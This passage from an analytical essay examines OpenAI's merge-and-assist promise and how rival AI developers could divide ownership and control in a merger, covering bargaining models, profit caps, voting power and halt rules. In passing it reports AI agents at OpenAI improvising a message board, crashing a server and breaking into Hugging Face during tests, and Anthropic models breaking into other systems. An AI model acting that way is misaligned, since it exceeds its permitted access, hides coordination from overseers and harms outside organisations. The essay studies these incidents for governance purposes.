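This reading fits the text, but it gives the promise little effect when two companies are level, which is when it matters most. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor each have a 70% chance of building AGI within two years. The competitor passes the Charter's two-year test, but it has not come close to building AGI before OpenAI, so OpenAI carries on. If the competitor has made the same promise, it carries on too, and they keep racing. Ignoring the words "before we do" does not help, because each company would then have to stop and assist the other. A workable version would need a rule for ties, such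 as a merger on equal terms, and probably an outside judge with access to both companies' unreleased models.

OpenAI could also deny that any competitor is safety-conscious enough. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had worked at both companies and accused both of recklessness. Anthropic's head of alignment research, Evan Hubinger, responded that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Altman told Fortune in the same week that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. But Hubinger's estimate covers AI in general, and a company can take safety seriously while working in a dangerous industry. Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but OpenAI's own record on that is arguably worse.

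The Charter's definition of AGI also lets OpenAI argue that its commitment to stop competing does not yet apply. A system that writes excellent software and proves theorems may still not outperform people at "most economically valuable work", particularly if that includes physical jobs. Altman can call an internal system AGI in an interview without conceding that it meets the Charter's definition. The Charter also gives the two-year test only as an example of a possible trigger.

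The literal conditions of OpenAI's promise have probably not been met, mainly because of the words "before we do". But OpenAI's stated reason for the promise was the danger of a late race with too little time for safety, and Altman and Amodei both described something close to that in September 2026. Altman said then that OpenAI could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on safety, and that companies could not let egos or profits get in the way. When Fortune asked why he did not get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and make a plan, he said he thought that would happen. He was talking about a pact between separate companies. That summer, the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* had urged developers to adopt "merge-and-assist" clauses "and take them seriously".

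### Whether the promise still binds OpenAI

The promise once had some legal support. Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the operating agreement of its for-profit arm put the Charter's principles ahead of any duty to make money, as *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* explains. Investors who accepted those terms would have found it hard to complain if OpenAI gave up profits to help a competitor, but the terms did not by themselves give anyone the power to make OpenAI help. Some insiders doubted that it ever would. *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit* quotes a statement by Todor Markov, a former employee, who called the Charter and mission "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public".

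The restructuring turned the profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. California's attorney general agreed not to oppose this in return for a list of commitments. The attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Courts in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

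It is debatable whether this obliges OpenAI to follow the Charter or only to keep it on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, argues that the company must adopt the Charter as its working principles. The words "will use" support that, and the attorney general relied on OpenAI's statements when he agreed not to object. But the only action the sentence requires is publication, and the campaign's checklist marks OpenAI as compliant because the Charter is still online. The agreement also covers only its two parties, so Anthropic could not use it to demand assistance. The attorney general would struggle to enforce the promise too, because OpenAI has left its details to future case-by-case agreements.

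OpenAI then published a new set of principles on April 26, 2026, without the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI would therefore cooperate for a while and then continue its own work, whereas under the Charter it would stop competing and another project would finish the work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also describes a broader shift in emphasis from the long-term risks of AGI in 2018 to economic benefits and the distribution of power in 2026.

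A day later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped a different AGI clause that people sometimes confuse with this one. The dropped clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI (Willison, 2026). Its removal did not change the Charter.

OpenAI has not said that the new principles replace the old ones, but its policy agenda of June 2026 named the five new principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). In September the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause in it. Altman had promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which makes the silence about the clause harder to excuse. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the promise in the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. Investors would also want to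 know before buying shares in a public listing, because keeping that promise could cost them most of their expected profits.

So OpenAI has made a public promise and never withdrawn it, but a court probably would not enforce it. OpenAI's directors could still choose to honour it. A full merger or a sale of major assets would need the written approval of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the nonprofit would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from November 2026.

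Altman and Brockman have since made a case for staying separate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, they proposed shared safety standards and wrote that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If they are right, keeping the Charter's promise would leave the project OpenAI helped with one less competitor to limit its power, a drawback that OpenAI did not mention in 2018.

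## How would ownership be divided?

Before two developers could merge, they would have to agree on how much of the new company each side's owners would get. Even colleagues can fail at this, as OpenAI's founders did in 2017 when Musk wanted a majority of the shares. Competing developers may also fail to agree because each expects to win the race and so believes it would be giving up more than it received.

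### What each side would bring

Each developer would contribute computing power, models, staff, customers and cash, and only the cash is easy to value. Anthropic, for example, expects to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 stock market listing and a private share sale held alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Much of a developer's computing power may belong to someone else. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of data-centre capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's chips. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, regardless of how much capacity it uses. These contracts are valuable while chips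 are scarce. But a merged developer would still owe the money if it trained one model instead of two, or paused for safety, so a partner might reasonably count the contracts as debts.

Customers are also hard to value. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing models. A developer can lose its lead in model quality between signing a merger and completing it, and its staff can leave.

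The usual solution is to divide the new company in proportion to what investors think each old one is worth. But these valuations change quickly. Forge Global, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. By early June, Fortune (2026) put it at $965 billion, and the November listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. If a partner had been worth $500 billion throughout, Anthropic's owners would have received 43% of a merged company in February, 66% in June and 75% in November.

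Each company also knows things about its unreleased models that investors do not. If one company is willing to merge at the market price, the other may suspect that the first company's latest training run went badly.

### When both companies expect to win

Suppose the first company to build AGI safely wins a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. If two companies race, AGI is built safely 70% of the time, and if they merge, 90% of the time. A company that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning if the race ends safely expects 42 from racing (60% of 70), so it will refuse any merger that gives it less than 42. If the other company is equally confident, they need 84 between them. The merged company is worth 90, so a deal is possible, and each side must get between 46.7% and 53.3% of the shares.

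If each developer puts its own chance at 70%, each needs 49. Together they need 98, so no division of 90 can satisfy both. At least one must be overestimating its chance, since their true chances cannot add up to more than 100%, but each believes its own estimate is right.

Dividing ownership by market value can prevent a deal that both companies would accept on other terms. Suppose each company thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, but investors give A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. Dividing by market value gives A 54 and B 36. B wants at least 42, so it refuses, although both companies would have accepted equal shares.

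In general, a deal is possible when the chance of a good outcome from merging is at least the chance of a good outcome from racing multiplied by the sum of the two companies' estimates of their own chances of winning. The table shows how much ownership would be left after giving each company the minimum share it would accept. A negative number means no deal is possible.

| Each company's estimate of its own chance of winning | Racing ends well 70% of the time, merging 90% | Racing 70%, merging 98% | Racing 50%, merging 90% |
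|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| **60%** | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| **70%** | −8 | 0 | 20 |
| **80%** | −22 | −14 | 10 |

A larger safety gain makes agreement easier, but the effect depends on whether the merger becomes safer or racing looks more dangerous. When each company puts its chance of winning the race at 70%, making the merger one percentage point safer adds 1 to the room for agreement. Learning that racing is one point more dangerous adds 1.4, because it lowers what both companies expect from racing. Evidence that racing is dangerous may therefore do more to bring overconfident rivals together than a safer plan for the merged company.

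In Gan's figures, the chance of a safe outcome is 47% if two labs race and 94% if they keep a common pace. Ignoring the profits lost by waiting, two companies could then barely reach a deal even if each were certain of winning the race. But if outsiders limit the delay to a year, the 94% falls to 53%, and a deal becomes impossible once each company puts its own chance of winning above about 56%.

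Companies may also disagree about whose victory would be more dangerous. Suppose each gives itself a 60% chance of winning and thinks its own victory would end well 90% of the time, but its rival's only 40% of the time. Each still believes that racing ends well 70% of the time overall, but now expects 54 from racing, so together they need 108 and cannot agree. Something like this probably applies to the real developers, several of which were founded by people who did not trust an existing one.

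The example also leaves out two things that favour a deal. It treats a disaster as no worse than losing. If each side's owners would lose 50 in a disaster, two companies that each put their chance at 70% would need only 39 each, and a deal would be possible. It also assumes that owners do not mind risk. At 70%, racing offers a 49% chance of 100, while an equal merger offers a 90% chance of 50. Racing is worth slightly more on average, but many people would prefer the merger, especially employees with most of their savings in one company's shares.

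### Letting later results decide the shares

When two companies disagree about who is ahead, they can in effect bet on it by agreeing that whichever turns out to have the better model will get a larger share of the merged company. Suppose each thinks it has a 70% chance of having the better model, and the winner's share is 65%. Each then expects an average share of 56% (70% of 65% plus 30% of 35%). If the merged company is worth 90, that share is worth just over 50, which is more than the 49 each needed. Any winner's share above about 61% would be enough.

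The developers could not bet on who would have won the race, because a merger means nobody finds out. They would have to bet on something else, such as each side's revenue over the next year or its models' scores on an agreed test. But then the two sides would still be competing after the merger, and each would have a reason to hide research from the other and rush its own. One way to avoid this is to bet on something neither side can still change. For example, each could give its latest unreleased model to an outside evaluator on the day they sign, and the evaluator could compare the models afterwards.

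AI companies already use milestones of other kinds. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, will receive more shares if the company reaches a particular valuation (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). At the end of 2025, those rights were worth about $26.8 billion, on top of $140.2 billion in ordinary equity (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Zinner reports that the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. These milestones reward growth, so in a merger meant to reduce risk, they would give the side that needed a higher valuation a reason to oppose delays.

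### Influence that follows the better forecaster

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider two parties who will share an AI system and must choose its policy in advance. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if both parties hold the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their interests, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with weights that never change. Critch and Russell prove that this fails when the parties' beliefs differ.

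In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

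No robot with fixed weights can give them both 27. Whatever the cake's colour, such a robot gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the robot then sees. If both start at one half and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 90% and Bob's 10%, so Alice gets the cake.

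Critch mainly wanted to prevent races between countries that cannot agree on what a shared system should do. Giving more weight over time to the goals of whichever party predicts better makes sharing more attractive to parties who are each confident in their own predictions.

However, the rule could work against a cautious partner. Suppose two equal partners jointly run a powerful system. One thinks the chance of a serious accident is 10% each month, and the other thinks it is 1%. After a year without an accident, the cautious partner's weight has fallen from 50% to 24%. An accident the next month would raise it to 76%, but that would be too late if the accident was a catastrophe. The partners could reduce this problem by betting only profits and keeping safety decisions out of the bet.

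Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change its mind after hearing the other's reasons. They acknowledge that the parties must still be willing to keep the agreement after the bets are settled. A developer that lost most of its influence might prefer to leave.

### Reducing what the winner can keep

A profit cap can also make a merger possible. Suppose the two companies that each put their own chance at 70% and could not agree are capped, so that each company's owners may keep at most 60 and the rest goes to charity. Each side now expects 29.4 from racing (70% of 70% of 60). An equal merger gives each side 50 if things go well, which is below the cap, so each expects 45 and should merge.

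The cap must apply to each group of owners separately. If it instead limited any company's total profit to 60, each group would still expect 29.4 from racing, but half of the merged company would be worth only 27.

OpenAI capped its investors' returns from 2019. Microsoft could receive up to 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. In late 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion on condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without caps, which it did a year later. A cap that owners can remove when they need money is a weak basis for a merger, since each side may expect the other to push for its removal as large profits get closer.

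The windfall clause is a related proposal from O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rates work like income tax bands, measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
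|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | Nothing |
| **0.1% to 1%** | 1% |
| **1% to 10%** | 20% |
| **Above 10%** | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would donate about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning that much every year from 2060, they put the expected cost of the promise to donate at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. That was roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. A company that now put its chance at 60% would face an expected cost of about $39 billion, or more if the profits came sooner, so the best time to ask the leading developers to sign has probably passed.

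The clause would help people who own no shares in any developer but would still suffer from an accident or lose their jobs. It might also make some developers' staff less afraid of a rival winning, since the public would share the gains. But the rates would penalise some mergers. In the 2060 example, two companies that each earned 1% of gross world product would together donate about $48 billion, while a merged company with the same total profit would donate $560 billion. A merger agreement could correct for this by applying the bands to each side's half of the profits.

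O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that governments should simply tax such profits. They accept that taxation might be better, but point out that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders. They also worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying.

### Owning part of a rival

Companies that cannot agree on a merger might still agree to swap some shares. Suppose each of two companies thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the chance of a good outcome is 70% if they compete without a swap. An equal merger would have to raise the chance of a good outcome to 98% to satisfy both. If they stay separate and swap a quarter of their shares, each expects 60% of the prize when things go well (three quarters of 70% plus a quarter of 30%), so the swap has to raise that chance only to 82%.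 It is less clear that a swap would make them careful enough to achieve this.

Most of today's large stakes are one-way, with one company owning part of another that holds no large stake in return. The figures for OpenAI date from its restructuring in October 2025, and later fundraising may have reduced them. Those for Anthropic date from its listing.

| Owner | Developer | Stake | Share of an equally merged OpenAI and Anthropic |
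|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | OpenAI | About 27% | 13.5%, plus its Anthropic shares |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | OpenAI | 26% | 13% |
| **Amazon** | Anthropic | 14.6% | 7.3%, plus any OpenAI shares |
| **Google** | Anthropic | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| **Google** | SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shares worth $94.1 billion in July 2026 | Not affected |

The SpaceX figure comes from a briefing in The Information. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold $26 billion of shares in the private sale to Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. In early 2026, OpenAI stood to receive up to $60 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Ebrahim.

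Google is the clearest case of a frontier developer that owns part of its rivals. But Fortune reports that a contract limits Google to 15% of Anthropic, which is probably too small a stake to make Google much more careful. In the invented example from the start, where a company earned 4 by rushing past a careful rival and 3 if both were careful, a company that kept all its own profits would need to own at least a third of its rival before caution became worthwhile.

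These investments also fund the competition between AI developers. Google and Amazon have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, by Lichtenberg's count. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as a hedge that lets a large technology company profit even if its own AI work fails. A hedged company may care less about losing, which should make it more careful, but its investment also gives its rival more money to develop AI faster.

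Economists have studied a similar question in other industries, where the same investment funds often own shares in several competitors (common ownership). *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimates that common ownership made US airline tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average route. The paper compares changes in fares with changes in a measure that combines the airlines' market shares and the overlap between their owners. It also uses the merger of two large fund managers, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares.

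Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They found that the measure's link with prices came from the market shares it includes, not from who owned the airlines. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested two explanations of cereal prices in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*. The explanation that companies maximised their own profits fitted the data better than the explanation that they took their shareholders' other holdings into account.

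Part of the dispute is about how a fund that owns a few per cent of several companies could influence the prices they charge, since fund managers do not set them. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such funds can do so just by leaving the companies' executives with weaker incentives to compete. The researchers found that executives' pay depends less on their company's performance where common ownership is greater.

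A finding that shared ownership does not reduce competition is good news for consumers, who usually pay higher prices when competition falls, but bad news for anyone hoping that shared ownership will slow an AI race. The evidence is too divided to rely on funds that own shares in every developer to slow the race. Google's stake in Anthropic avoids part of this problem, because Google's managers can take the stake's value into account in their own decisions without having to influence anyone else. The stake must still be large enough, and the managers' bonuses must not depend on beating Anthropic.

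### Who else would have to agree

A merger involving Anthropic would normally need approval from its board and then its shareholders, so two chief executives could not complete a deal on their own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share with no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). So the founders could probably block a merger that every other shareholder wanted, and the trust's directors could block one that the founders wanted.

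Anthropic's employees have a special class of shares that lets them vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An exchange rate that undervalued any developer's shares would also cost its researchers money and give them a reason to leave.

Regulators would want to know that the OpenAI Foundation had received a fair price for its shares, which pay for charitable work. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation, Ebrahim notes. An equal merger with Anthropic would halve the OpenAI Foundation's percentage stake and could end its control of OpenAI. The Foundation might accept this for the sake of safety, but it would have to explain why the merger served its mission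 better than keeping control.

Investors' existing contracts can be as hard to settle as their shares. Before OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits, which became a stake of about 27% (The Decoder). OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with two attorneys general before it could complete the restructuring, which involved only one developer. Microsoft also sells OpenAI computing power and other services. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. If OpenAI merged with Anthropic, which mainly uses Amazon's data centres, Microsoft might care more about keeping that business than about a few extra shares.

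Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and neither do Nvidia's new shares. These companies could still object to a merger through their supply and financing contracts. Nvidia may have the most to lose from a successful merger, because two developers that trained one model instead of two might buy fewer chips. Google would own part of the merged company and might benefit from having one fewer competitor, but the merged company could be stronger than Google.

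## Who would decide what is built and when to stop?

After agreeing on their shares, two developers would still have to agree on who makes decisions. They could settle some matters in the founding agreement, such as how much computing power each contributes. But nobody can foresee every model, test result and accident that a joint project might face.

In the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI faced decisions that a contract signed a year earlier would be unlikely to have covered, such as how to respond to AI agents using a message board. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May a team at OpenAI noticed agents on separate tasks exchanging messages on a board they had improvised. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity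 tests three days later.

### What ownership settles when the contract does not

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines the owner of an asset as the party that holds every right over it that the contract leaves out. The paper calls these residual rights of control. In a joint AI project, the main assets are the data centres and the model weights. If something happens that the agreement does not cover, whoever owns the data centre decides whether the training run continues, and the other partner can only bargain.

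Ownership also affects what partners invest in before they negotiate access. Say A could spend 6 developing a safety test that would be worth 10, but only if A can run it on the joint model. If B owns the weights, it can refuse access until A hands over half the benefit. A would get 5 for spending 6, so it doesn't develop the test. If A owns the weights, it keeps all 10, so it develops the test.

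*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the theory to many owners. In its model, no more than one party should have a veto over any asset, which is a problem for joint projects. If A and B could each veto the use of the weights, B could still demand half the benefit, so A would still not develop the test.

The model assumes that the work is useful, but a mutual veto also discourages each partner from spending on new capabilities, which may be an advantage if those capabilities are dangerous. The partners could limit the harm to safety work by guaranteeing in the contract that safety researchers from either side always have access.

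### A contract that depended on the word "AGI"

Partners can also name an event in advance that will change their rights. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so a loose definition was bound to cause trouble. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows their attempts to fix it:

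| Date | How the companies would settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI |
|---|---|
| **2019** | OpenAI's public definition: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| **2023** | A profit test: systems able to earn the maximum owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| **October 2025** | OpenAI declares AGI, and an independent expert panel checks the claim |
| **April 2026** | The question no longer affects payments, which run until 2030 |

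The profit test was easier to apply, but a system could be dangerous long before it could earn $100 billion. The panel only partly solved the problem, because under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, it could check a declaration of AGI but not make one. If the panel had confirmed a declaration, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, so OpenAI still had a reason to declare early. The companies dropped the idea six months later. Microsoft says the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the panel never had a declaration to check.

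In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that extending Microsoft's rights to AGI removed OpenAI's option not to sell AGI at all if that was best for humanity. But the change also has a benefit, since neither company now has a financial incentive to misdescribe how capable a model is. Partners in a joint project would have that incentive if they promised to stop at "AGI" or "unacceptable risk". They would need to agree on who interprets these terms, preferably someone whose income does not depend on the answer.

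### Ways to divide control

The simplest way to share control is to give each partner some seats on a board that decides by majority. The partners can also list decisions that need everyone's consent. In ordinary joint ventures, these often include budgets, new owners and the sale of the business. An AI project might add very large training runs, model releases and any transfer of model weights. A long list is more likely to cover the decisions that turn out to matter, but it also lets a small partner block almost anything.

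The partners can separate control from profit by issuing special shares that carry extra votes, or the right to appoint directors, but no claim on earnings. They can give these shares to outside trustees who have no money at stake. Shares can also carry a claim on profits without votes, but a partner may come to resent having no vote, as Nissan did with its stake in Renault.

Two equal partners can still reach a deadlock. Joint venture agreements often refer a dispute to the two chief executives, then to a mediator or an expert. Some agreements give the chair a casting vote, but then the partners are not really equal. If these steps fail, a buy-out clause can end the partnership. In a common version called Russian roulette, one partner names a price for half of the company, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. This encourages a fair offer, since a partner that names too low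 a price may have to sell at it.

A buy-out clause works badly when the dispute is about safety. Suppose A and B each own half of a project and disagree about releasing a model. A wants to delay the release and values each half at 40, while B wants to release the model at once and values each half at 60. If B names a price of 50, A sells rather than buys, and the partner that saw less danger gets the whole project. If A could not raise the money to buy, B could name 30 and get A's half for even less. The agreement should therefore suspend the buy-out clause during a safety dispute and keep the model unreleased until the partners resolve it.

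### Votes and power

If three companies own 49%, 48% and 3% of a joint project and vote in proportion to their shares, any two of them can form a simple majority, but none can do so alone. When decisions need only a simple majority, the smallest owner therefore has as much voting power as the largest.

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure this in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). List every group of owners that could win a vote, then count how often each owner is decisive, meaning that the group would lose without it. Here the winning groups are the three possible pairs and all three owners together. Both members of a pair are decisive, but nobody is decisive when all three agree. Each owner is therefore decisive twice, and each has a third of the power. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, only groups containing both large owners can win:

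| Share of votes | Share of power, simple majority | Share of power, two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| **49%** | One third | One half |
| **48%** | One third | One half |
| **3%** | One third | None |

Under a simple majority rule, the 3% stake is worth far more than 3% of the profits, because either large owner could buy it and take control. The partners would need to restrict its sale. If there are only two owners, with 51% and 49%, the smaller one has no power under a simple majority rule but can veto decisions under a two-thirds rule. Intelsat's members got similar protection by requiring that important decisions have some non-American votes.

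Banzhaf's measure treats all alliances as equally likely, which they rarely are. For example, if the smallest owner rents its computers from the largest, the two will probably vote together.

A two-thirds rule can also help or harm safety, depending on what the owners vote on. Either large owner can stop a training run if continuing it requires a two-thirds vote, but can keep it going if stopping it requires one. The founding agreement should therefore make stopping the default and require a two-thirds vote to continue.

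### Who may order a halt

In a three-partner version of the earlier shutdown example, each partner independently recognises a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of months. An outside body judges as well as any one partner.

| Who can order a halt | Real dangers caught | Months with a needless halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one partner** | 99% | 14% |
| **Any two of the three** | 90% | 0.7% |
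| **All three together** | 51% | 0.01% |
| **The outside body alone** | 80% | 5% |

If any one partner can order a halt, a needless halt happens about every seven months, compared with about once in 11 years under majority rule. The partners would be examining the same model, probably with the same test results, so they would often miss the same dangers. If 15% of dangers go unnoticed by every partner, and each partner still catches 80% overall, the partners would catch 85% when any one of them can order a halt and 84% under majority rule, so improving the tests would help more than changing the voting rule.

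These figures also depend on everyone voting honestly. A partner whose products were selling badly could order a halt to hold back the others or to catch up in secret. Under majority rule, two partners who need the revenue can outvote the one that found the problem, or buy a partner's vote with a larger share of the profits. An outside body has no product to sell, but it depends on the company for information. It may also be too cautious, since people will blame it for a disaster but seldom thank it for a useful product.

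The partners could combine these rules by letting any one partner order an immediate two-week halt, which only a majority or the outside body could extend. Given the false alarms in the table, needless halts would stop the project for about 7% of the time. A partner would gain less from abusing this power if the halt also applied to its own comparable systems.

Halting a training run is harder than halting a release. The agreement can require approval before anyone releases a model, but a training run or an internal test continues unless somebody intervenes, and engineers are usually the first to notice a problem. The July break-ins happened during testing, so a committee that only approved releases would have acted too late. Staff on duty would need the authority to stop a run and a promise that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

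### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has given part of this power to the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's special shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders would gain or lose. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors.

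Kolter testified during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two model delays and caused others by asking for more information, according to Not For Private Gain. He recalled no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence so far that such a body can delay a release at a frontier developer. But OpenAI has not said which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether they prevented anything serious.

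The Hugging Face incident is less encouraging. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and realised this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, but the committee cannot halt something the company has not noticed or not told it about.

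Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources to do its job, since its members work part-time and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. The campaign also criticises Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, for testifying that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his answer is weak evidence of how he sees the committee.

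Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, said the arrangement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has since made the Foundation's board somewhat more independent by adding the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The Foundation also has a reason to hurry, because it has a right to extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

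OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. If doubling the speed of training counts, the directors may consider only the mission; otherwise, they may consider profits too. Grossman and Hart describe this kind of gap, and in practice OpenAI's managers probably fill it. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or a delegate takes advice from an internal group and then decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

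Shareholders also have some power over the board. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote and the stakes were still those of October 2025, the other shareholders would need the support of either Microsoft or the Foundation to reach two-thirds. Only the Foundation can choose the replacements.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

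The trustees who elect four of Anthropic's seven directors choose their own successors. The founders can elect the other three directors through their special share. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, so four founders can outvote all the other shareholders. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

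The trust has not always used its rights in full. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, leaving it with three of the six remaining directors, and the seat was still empty in late October. The trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to. Under the company charter in force before the stock market listing, the chief executive broke ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The directors do not necessarily vote in blocs, but even with all three of its directors, the trust would have been one vote short of stopping a decision.

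Anthropic's employees can check the trust's power. For one of the trust's four seats, a committee of the board can reject the trust's choice and let employees vote instead. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders and employees together could therefore leave the trust with only three seats it can rely on, which seems to be what Mowshowitz means when he writes that they can overrule it.

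One argument for this check is that the trustees might make a bad choice. Another is that employees can already overrule a board by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But many employees own shares, which gives them a financial reason to oppose a halt that would lower the share price.

It is unclear how much power the trust has to stop a particular model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as an opaque body that can stop company decisions, but the trust appears to do so mainly through the directors it elects. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would probably cover handing weights to a joint project. Kevin Frazier, a law researcher at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule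 that sends release decisions to the board.

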